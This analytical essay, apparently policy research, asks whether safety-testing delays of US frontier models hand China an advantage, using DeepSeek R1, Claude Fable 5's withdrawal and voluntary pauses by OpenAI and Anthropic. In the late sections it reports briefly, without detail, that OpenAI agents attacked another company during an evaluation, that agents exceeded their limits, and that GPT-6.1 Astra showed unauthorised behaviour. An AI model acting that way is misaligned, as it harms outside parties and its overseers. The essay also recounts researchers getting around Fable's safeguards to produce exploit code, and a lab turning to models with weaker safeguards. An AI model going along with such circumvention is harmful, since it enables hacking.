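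Kevin Xu, who visited most of China's leading AI labs in 2026, writes in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that delaying or restricting the release of models like Mythos and Fable would "not really" change the situation. He says independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot train on US models' outputs because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. If the practice stopped for good, he expects the independents would be set back temporarily, then find other sources of data.

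Xu noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the big companies' labs copying its models' outputs. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest copying campaign on record, and Xiaomi of a smaller one. At least one big company apparently wants American outputs very much, even if it may not need them. Xu may still be right that China could replace the copied data, since it could pay experts to write worked examples, as American companies do. But that would take longer than a few weeks, so the argument applies better to a permanent ban than to a short review.

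During a delay of a few weeks, the obvious substitute for a new American model is an older one. More than half of MiniMax's traffic did not move to the new Claude model. Alibaba's campaign from May to July collected reasoning from Opus 4.6 and 4.7, even though Opus 4.8 was available for most of that time. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open training data have struggled to benefit from switching to stronger models. This evidence suggests that *s* is well below 1 for a 30-day delay. MiniMax's split doesn't imply that *s* is 0.5, because the share of traffic sent to a model doesn't measure how much progress came from it.

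A delay also can't keep an idea secret once the developer has announced it. Epoch AI notes that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Once rivals know that something works, they know where to put their effort. When Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do, Chinese developers learned that such a model was possible, although they couldn't use it. Researchers can spread an idea even before it is announced, by talking to each other or changing jobs.

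Copiers can also turn to another American company. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because of its safeguards. Anthropic says that Z.ai's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. If only one company holds back a model, Chinese developers can learn from a competitor's model of similar ability. A review covering every leading American developer would delay copying more than one company acting alone could, provided that their models came out of review at the same time.

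## DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first in a series of models trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of similar ability, 130 days later, on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

R1 is a useful case because no American testing law delayed o1, the release dates are public, and DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained R1.

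### Three ways to count the gap

Sacks used the 130-day interval when he told Fox News that R1 was comparable to a model that had come out about four months earlier. But the gap could also be 69 or 34 days, depending on which models are compared.

DeepSeek put an early version, R1-Lite-Preview, online on November 20, 2024, 69 days after the release of o1-preview. DeepSeek (2024) described it as equal to o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks. According to the company's figures in *Reasoning Revealed*, it solved 52.5 per cent of problems from the AIME contest, compared with 44.6 per cent for o1-preview, but scored lower than o1-preview on graduate-level science and one of two coding tests.

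The finished R1 competed with a stronger model, the version of o1 that OpenAI had released 34 days earlier, on December 17. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME to o1's 79.2, but o1 was ahead on hard science questions (75.7 to 71.5) and far ahead on factual recall (47.0 to 30.1). OpenAI's lead was longer than 34 days, though, because when it launched o1-preview in September, OpenAI (2024) also published test results for the next version, which was still in development.

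### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general model whose weights appeared online on December 25, 2024, before the company announced it, as Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base*. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes V3's low cost mainly to efficient engineering. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it consists of many specialised parts ("experts") and sends each token to a few of them. It also compresses its record of earlier text to save memory, and DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with low-precision numbers.

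DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 with slower connections between chips to comply with the American export rules of 2022, and the US government banned its sale to China in October 2023. DeepSeek partly got around the slow connections by having the chips calculate while they exchanged data.

DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model by using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (Guo, Yang et al., 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them against the known solution or ran the code. DeepSeek then converted each answer's reward *r* into an advantage, *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training made answers with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely. If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn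 a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

DeepSeek did not show the first version, R1-Zero, how to reason, but its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training as it learned to write longer answers and check its own work. Its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added worked examples, mostly correct answers from its own models, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness.

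### What the published cost leaves out

DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The company didn't publish R1's additional cost until September 2025, when a revised version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature*. The additional training took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this is on top of the cost of the base model, so the two together cost about $5.9 million.

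The V3 figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The R1 figure leaves out trials on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on other chips. Neither includes salaries or the price of the chips. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Amodei, cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. If so, DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from an American lab's.

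The V3 figure is credible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that training a model of V3's design would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, which is close to the reported number.

R1's training time matters more to the question of delay than its price. The two main reinforcement learning runs took a total of about 278 hours, or less than 12 days, on 512 chips. So once DeepSeek had a strong base model and a working method, it could produce a reasoning model within weeks.

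### The market reaction and three readings

On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, the largest one-day loss of value for any American company, according to NBC DFW. Fortune (2025) put the loss across US stocks at more than $1 trillion. DeepSeek's lower price was probably one reason. VentureBeat reported that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. But the fall is poor evidence about the size of the US lead, because investors may have sold Nvidia's shares because they expected AI to need fewer chips, rather than because they thought China was catching up. They were also slow to react, since V3 and its cost had been public for a month.

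Sacks thought R1 showed that the US lead was fragile and that regulation would waste it. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, he wrote that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 is good evidence that the lead was fragile, because few people had expected a Chinese company to match o1 so soon, but it doesn't support his claim about regulation. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report to the government and share their safety test results, but it didn't make them wait before release. The order was in force when OpenAI launched o1-preview, and Trump rescinded it on the day R1 came out.

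Amodei thought V3 and R1 were roughly what anyone following the industry's costs should have expected. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. V3 came out some months after the American models it resembled, so it should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He counted its somewhat weaker performance as another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model in his comparison, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, V3 would have cost $3.75 million on this trend, which is less than DeepSeek reported.

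On this view, V3 was close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and R1 caught up faster only because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. Raising spending on this training from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies could briefly keep pace. Amodei expected this to end as spending grew, and concluded that DeepSeek's success made chip controls more important. His company competes with DeepSeek, but Chinese researchers and investors at a private meeting also thought that computing power would matter in the long run (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). His forecast that keeping up would soon become harder has held up less well, since most estimates from 2026 still put Chinese models only months behind.

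If Amodei is right that followers catch up fastest just after a new method appears, a review of fixed length takes up the largest share of the lead at that point. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". He proposed using chip controls to build a lead of perhaps two years, then spending six months of it on safety.

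A third reading is that ideas spread too quickly for any lead to last. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that DeepSeek had built new ideas on other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. OpenAI kept most of o1's method secret, but its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on the day o1 launched, disclosed that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use a chain of thought. Ideas then spread from DeepSeek's R1 to other researchers. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all the reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

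As a further example, the policy analyst Adam Thierer told a House committee that Alibaba announced a model better than R1 within days. But Alibaba had compared its model with V3, so the announcement is weak evidence of how fast reasoning methods spread. The third reading also leaves out what a company needs to use an idea. DeepSeek already had a strong base model and thousands of chips, and most companies that read OpenAI's announcement had neither.

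### If OpenAI had held o1-preview for 30 days

R1 shows that a Chinese company could follow an American one within months even when no American testing law was slowing US companies down. That weakens the suggestion that avoiding such a law is enough to protect the US lead. But a law could still have shortened the lead further by delaying American models.

The American and British AI safety institutes, the forerunners of CAISI and UK AISI, did some testing on a research version of o1-preview after OpenAI voluntarily gave them early access. OpenAI's announcement mentions no delay. Suppose instead that a law had delayed the finished model's release by 30 days, to October 12, 2024.

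If DeepSeek's work didn't depend on the release of o1-preview, R1 would still have come out on January 20, and the interval would have shrunk by 23 per cent, from 130 days to 100. If DeepSeek couldn't make progress without o1-preview, R1 would have come out on February 19 and the interval would still have been 130 days. OpenAI would also have had another 30 days to work on later models before R1 appeared. The table also covers R1-Lite-Preview and a 90-day hold, the maximum in Trump's abandoned draft order.

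| Case | o1-preview | R1-Lite-Preview | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | September 12 | November 20 (69 days later) | January 20 (130 days later) |
| 30-day hold, DeepSeek independent | October 12 | November 20 (39 days later) | January 20 (100 days later) |
| 30-day hold, DeepSeek dependent | October 12 | December 20 (69 days later) | February 19 (130 days later) |
| 90-day hold, DeepSeek independent | December 11 | November 20 (21 days earlier) | January 20 (40 days later) |
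| 90-day hold, DeepSeek dependent | December 11 | February 18 (69 days later) | April 20 (130 days later) |

The fourth row shows this case's best argument against long reviews. With a 90-day hold and an independent DeepSeek, the public would have got a Chinese reasoning model three weeks before the American one, even though OpenAI had finished its model first. A 30-day hold would not have changed the order under either assumption.

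DeepSeek could have depended on o1-preview in two ways, by copying its outputs or by learning from OpenAI that the method worked. OpenAI alleged copying, but there is little sign that R1 needed o1's outputs. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, and Guo and colleagues write that the later version of o1 was hard to reach from mainland China. They acknowledge that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models. But V3's knowledge cutoff was July 2024, before o1-preview came out, so those answers probably came from older models. DeepSeek also told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure of that, but said other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without such examples.

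It is harder to tell how much DeepSeek learned from the announcement. Its researchers had published their reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so they were already working on this approach. OpenAI's results may still have persuaded the company to commit more people and chips. If half of DeepSeek's progress had depended on o1-preview, a 30-day hold would have reduced the interval to 115 days. But OpenAI could have announced its results during the review, and DeepSeek would then have learned that the method worked on the same day it actually did. On balance, it is more accurate to assume that DeepSeek worked independently, and a 30-day hold would probably have shortened the interval by closer to 30 days than to zero.

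That loss might have been temporary. According to Epoch AI's *o1-preview*, the model ranked second of the 71 models tracked at its release and has since fallen to 151st of 247. Losing thirty days of its lead could matter now only if OpenAI had lost customers, investment or data as a result.

By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier by CAISI's measure in May 2026. In July, Sacks warned again that the United States could lose the race, this time in response to Moonshot's Kimi K3, Axios reported.

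## The 19-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, customers lost access to an American frontier model for almost three weeks, whereas the 30-day hold on o1-preview is hypothetical. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, shut it off on June 12 to comply with a government order, and restored it on July 1. The order came after launch and was unrelated to any planned review, but the withdrawal is still the closest thing to a natural experiment on this question because 19 days is about as long as some of the reviews that politicians and companies have discussed.

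### An order about foreign nationals

Researchers at Amazon found that they could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of this, and at 5:21 pm on June 12 Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or its partners-only version, Mythos 5. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

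Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Blocking whole countries would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in America. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many requests arrive through other companies' software and automated agents. For those requests, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of people it had no direct dealings with. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

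The legal basis for the directive was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department treated a customer's remote use of a model as an export, although the department had long held in published opinions that remote access to cloud software isn't one. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

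Anthropic thought the danger was slight. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the shutdown kept very little from Chinese hackers. Anthropic had every reason to play down the danger, but it also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and judged them extremely strong.

The government relented in two steps. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on June 26 it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions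 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests, which it passes to Opus 4.8. The company promised to expand pre-release testing by giving government testers earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

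### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also delayed during these weeks. The company announced the model on June 26 but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it doesn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company agreed because it thought this was the best route to a wider release within weeks. The public launch followed on July 9, the date reported a day earlier in Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

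This case looks more like the scheme in the June 2 order than the Fable shutdown does. OpenAI had a model ready to show and partners were using it, but the public waited 13 days. The added delay may have been shorter, since OpenAI kept testing during the preview and might have wanted some of that time anyway.

The two interventions partly offset each other. Without them, Fable 5 would have been on the market for 17 days before GPT-5.6 arrived on June 26. Instead, customers could use Fable for 11 days before GPT-5.6 went public, three in June and eight in July, so Anthropic lost six days of its head start over OpenAI. The Chinese companies had no such delay, so Anthropic lost the full 19 days against Kimi K3.

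### Where customers went

The most detailed data on customers come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked each company's weekly share of the text that developers sent to models there, measured in tokens. It concluded that Anthropic had lost share mainly to Z.ai's GLM models, the newest of which, GLM-5.2, came out on June 16. The table groups the other four Chinese companies together.

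| Share of OpenRouter tokens | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All others | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 points from the week of Fable's launch, when developers trying the new model had pushed it up, and by 1.5 points from the week before the launch. Anthropic's traffic still grew by 23 per cent, from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week of June to about 5.6 trillion in the last, because total traffic grew by a third.

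GLM probably did not take most of the traffic that Anthropic lost. The five Chinese companies' combined share fell from 67.6 per cent in the week Fable launched to 65.8 per cent two weeks later, and Z.ai gained less than the 8.5 points that its four Chinese competitors lost. These figures fit developers switching from one cheap Chinese model to another at least as well as they fit developers giving up Claude. OpenAI gained 1.6 points, about half of what Anthropic lost. However, the data does not track individual customers, and some of the growth went to companies outside the table.

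The daily figures also suggest that developers did not rush from Fable to GLM. On the three days after the shutdown, GLM models handled 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, less than their usual 63 billion. That baseline is nearly 2 per cent of the market, so the zeros in the table can't be quite right. Traffic jumped only when Z.ai announced a better model, GLM-5.2, on June 16. It reached 262 billion tokens that day and 600 billion the next. Fable's absence may have made developers more willing to try GLM-5.2, but that effect can't be separated in these data from ordinary curiosity about a new model at a tenth of Fable's price.

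OpenRouter is also an unusual sample, because about two-thirds of its traffic goes to Chinese models. American businesses behave differently. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, based on the payments company's customer spending data, found that 43.5 per cent of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 points from June, and 39.7 per cent paid OpenAI, up 0.23 points. Businesses buying AI for the first time were still choosing American companies, and Anthropic's share reached 43.8 per cent in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

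Some business spending may have moved to OpenAI temporarily. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, which uses another company's card payments, found that Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI in July, so OpenAI must have been ahead in June. But OpenAI may have passed Anthropic before the shutdown. Spending that moves from one American company to another doesn't help China.

### What the shutdown cost Anthropic

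*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's order, and then recovered. Annualized sales rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Second-quarter revenue passed $11.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (Stanciuc, 2026), even though the quarter contained nearly all of the shutdown. Before the order, the company had projected $10.9 billion, as The Next Web reported at the time in *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It might have beaten that projection by more if Fable had stayed on sale.

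Among the businesses whose use Ramp could track by model, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4 per cent of spending on Anthropic's models in its first month back. If customers would have spent that share on it during the 19 days, at May's rate of sales, and none of them spent the money on another Claude model instead, Anthropic lost roughly $280 million, or 2.4 per cent of the quarter's revenue. The true loss was probably smaller, because Opus 4.8 was still available and, as The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* noted, most subscribers were due to get Fable at no extra charge until June 22. It would be larger if some customers left Anthropic altogether.

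The withdrawal's financial effects matter for the carry-over *f*, the fraction of a release delay that also delays the next model. A loss of $280 million is 0.4 per cent of the $65 billion Anthropic had just raised from investors, and would hardly affect how many chips the company could buy. Investors' reaction could matter more than lost sales. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, put the chance that Anthropic would price its shares for a stock market listing by May 21, 2027 at 88 per cent before the shutdown and 78 per cent during it, reasoning that the company would have to disclose that the government could switch off its main product. Anthropic had a prospectus ready by October, so any delay to its fundraising was evidently modest.

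Anthropic's growth slowed later in the summer. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and infers that sales barely rose between July and September. The timing does not fit well with the idea that a short delay does lasting harm. Analysts' estimates in 北向牧风, *Anthropic ARR 650亿引多方解读分歧，机构称增速放缓论据不足*, put Anthropic's share of its and OpenAI's combined new revenue above 70 per cent in both May and June. The share fell to 46 per cent in July, when Fable was back and GPT-5.6 had just gone public.

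Price explains the slowdown better than the withdrawal does. Fable 5 cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model in OpenAI's new series, and Hammond's sources thought older models could do most of what businesses needed. In Ramp's July data, Sol made up 23 per cent of business spending on OpenAI's models, double Fable's share of spending on Anthropic's models. The government had delayed both models within the same month, so the delay alone can't explain the difference.

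The terms of Fable's return may have hurt sales too, and restrictions that outlast a delay can cost a company more than the delay itself. Users complained about blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Ramp's chief economist also blamed data retention rules, which Hammond describes as the Trump administration's. But in its June 12 statement, Anthropic presented the 30-day retention of customer data as its own policy, adopted at launch to help it investigate misuse.

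### Two Chinese launches close together

GLM-5.2 came out four days after the shutdown began, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 fifteen days after it ended. Both were strong models, and the timing made it easy to argue that the US had held itself back while China caught up. *Quantitative Analysis* describes this argument as the common theme of press coverage that month.

The dates don't show that one thing caused the other. Companies spend months training a frontier model, so Z.ai can't have built GLM-5.2 in four days. Moonshot had 34 days between the order and its announcement of K3. DeepSeek's V3 took about 57 days of continuous computing on 2,048 chips, and K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is four times as large. Moonshot may have used many more chips, but it also had to prepare data, run experiments and test the result, so it must have started well before June 12.

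The shutdown could have affected when the Chinese companies launched and how much attention they got. A company with a finished model has an obvious reason to release it while a rival's is unavailable. The shutdown could also have slowed the Chinese companies slightly, because they might otherwise have trained on Fable 5's outputs, although they could still use Opus 4.8.

There is no sign that the lead itself changed. Anthropic's engineers still knew how to build Fable while customers had no access to it. Researchers usually date a model from its first release, so a gap calculated from June 9 is the same with or without the shutdown. The published estimates from May and July overlap, and none of the methods behind them could detect a 19-day change.

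During the withdrawal, the US lead among models that customers could buy shrank for some kinds of work. One company, Polylabs, called GLM-5.2 the best coding model available other than Fable. This stopped being relevant on July 1, when Fable became available again.

### The staff who lost access

The order also partly delayed development, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. An engineer in San Francisco with an Indian or British passport could not use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even to work on the next model. The letter of June 26 allowed these employees to use Mythos 5 again but, according to Mayer Brown, did not extend the exemption to Fable 5. Since the two share the same underlying model, these employees regained access to the more capable version after 14 days.

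Neither of Anthropic's statements gives the number of people affected or describes what happened to their projects. Suppose that 40 per cent of its researchers lost access to the model and that each worked 10 per cent more slowly without it. Anthropic would have lost about half a day of research over 14 days (14 × 0.4 × 0.1), or 1.7 days if they worked 30 per cent more slowly. Both percentages are guesses. The loss would approach two weeks only if both were very high, but the affected staff still had Opus 4.8 and their colleagues could keep using the newer model.

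An ordinary pre-release review would not bar anyone at the company from using its model. In this respect, the June order was harsher than anything in the testing proposals.

### How much it resembles a planned test

A review before launch would also disrupt customers less, because they would not yet depend on the model. In June, some customers had to remove Fable from their software at a few hours' notice. A planned 19-day delay should therefore lose a company less goodwill than the withdrawal did.

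In another way, the case may understate the harm from compulsory testing. The withdrawal happened once, and customers had reason to expect the model back. If every new American model were delayed by several weeks, some customers might keep a Chinese model ready. There are also only about four months of sales data, and that period includes a price dispute, several rival launches and a new classifier. With so much else going on, this one case can rule out a disaster, but it can't show that the withdrawal had no effect.

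Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Amazon's researchers still found their method within three days of release. A supporter of testing could argue that a longer review with more testers might have caught the problem and prevented the shutdown, and an opponent could reply that no review would have. Anthropic says that perfect protection against such methods is probably impossible. If officials recall a model whenever someone finds a narrow way around its safeguards, a 30-day review won't prevent recalls.

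### Foreign customers' trust

The withdrawal also harmed customers abroad, and this harm is the hardest to see in the American data. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said that the EU needed its own AI.

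Few countries can act on that. Fortune (2026) noted that foreign customers might switch to domestic models, but that only China has them and Europe has "no real answer". Woodward and Rogoyski also think that almost no one can train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Among other measures, they recommend keeping open-weight models in reserve, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that a customer runs on its own machines. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a short American shutdown could plausibly help China over several years.

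So far it is only plausible. Ramp's figures cover American businesses, and OpenRouter's don't separate foreign customers from domestic ones. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar orders could damage its reputation with customers and partners, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), but companies list possible harms in such documents whether or not any have occurred.

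Most of this harm came from cutting off people who already had the model, which a review before launch would not do. A review could still cause some of the same harm if Americans got access first. When the government approved Mythos 5 for American organisations on June 26, Anthropic's foreign partners in cyber defence had to keep waiting, and on June 30 the company was still negotiating to restore their access.

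## Delays that US companies chose for themselves

The government ordered the withdrawal of Fable 5, but American developers have also held back models and training runs by choice. These cases show how customers, investors and rivals reacted to a delay. They are limited as evidence because each company chose when to delay, and may have picked a time when waiting would do it little harm.

| What the company held back | Kind of delay | Length | Main reason | Who gained |
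|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Release | Nearly 9 months | Fear of fake news and spam | American researchers and companies |
| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | Release | 9 to 12 months | Fear of starting a race | OpenAI |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Release | 63 days until a related public model | Hacking ability | Partners in cyber defence, perhaps OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, August 2026) | Mostly release | 25 to 35 days | Hacking ability | Nobody obvious |
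| Some reinforcement learning (OpenAI, August 2026) | Development | 2 weeks | Security of research systems | Perhaps Anthropic |
| Training and evaluation of the strongest models (OpenAI, September 2026) | Development | 11 days | Agents exceeding their limits | Perhaps Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Release | Missed its October launch | Unauthorised behaviour | Unclear |
| Next pretraining run (Anthropic, November 2026) | Development | At least 6 weeks | Security and alignment | Too early to tell |
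| Use of a new model to build the next (Anthropic, from November 2026) | Development | 14 days per model | Limiting self-improvement | Too early to tell |

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in steps and the full model in November. By then, two computer science graduates of Brown University had published their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. CPM, an early Chinese model of the same type, came out about a year after the full GPT-2.

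Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of launching it, partly because it didn't want to set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and had an estimated 100 million users about two months later. Anthropic released Claude to the public on March 14, 2023, and Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot two days later in response to ChatGPT. Anthropic's delay helped OpenAI, another San Francisco company, but it may have slowed Chinese companies a little, because an earlier Claude might have alerted them sooner.

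Both delays were far longer than any review proposed in 2026, and American rivals took advantage of them. Chinese developers were too far behind at the time to benefit much, but in 2026 they were close enough that a delay of the same length could have let them launch first.

### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, and most customers waited 63 days for a model of the same class, until Fable 5 came out on June 9. No Chinese model could replace Mythos Preview in the meantime. CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April, to be about eight months behind the frontier. The strongest alternative was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April. Any customers Anthropic lost to OpenAI did not stop its growth, as its second-quarter revenue was more than 14 times that of a year earlier.

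GPT-6 Astra's delay is closer to that of a test lasting a few weeks. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. It planned to expand testing before any release and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, meaning it could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The model was on sale by September 11, which puts the launch 25 to 35 days after the August announcement, although OpenAI would have needed some of that time anyway.

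Customers still used Astra so heavily that OpenAI temporarily stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company short of chips loses few sales by launching a month later, because it could not have served many more customers in that month. This is the best evidence from 2026 that a release delay of about four weeks can cost a company little, but this may be true only while chips are scarce.

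When a check finds a serious fault, the delay can be much longer than the check. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back on September 28 (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The wait depends on how long the repair takes, and a critic of testing could fairly count that time as part of the delay caused by testing. A supporter could reply that customers would otherwise have found the fault.

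The decision may also have made the American lead look smaller. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been released and taken first place on Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have trailed by more than three points in October, even though what each country's developers could build would have been the same.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, as did many research projects involving Astra or hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: an attack that its agents had carried out on another company during an evaluation, and the evidence about Astra. According to Fortune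 (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. The company's policy had committed it to pausing if a model reached the critical level.

The pause delayed development, but research continued. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The pause may have helped by freeing chips for smaller experiments. The number of experiments is a poor measure of progress, since AI agents can run many trivial ones, and it doesn't show what OpenAI lost by leaving its largest run on hold. Still, the pause probably reduced the American lead by less than two full weeks.

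A permanent safeguard can set a company back more than a short pause. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. With a fixed number of chips, the company can do about 17 per cent less of that work. If the system covered all its training, the loss over a year would equal about two months of computing. The actual loss is smaller because the system covers only the riskiest work, but few people in the debate about China mention such losses.

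Anthropic kept going when OpenAI paused. It said that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic doesn't seem to have won many customers as a result. By one analysis, its sales barely rose between July and September. OpenAI's products stayed on sale throughout, and customers had no reason to notice that a training run had stopped.

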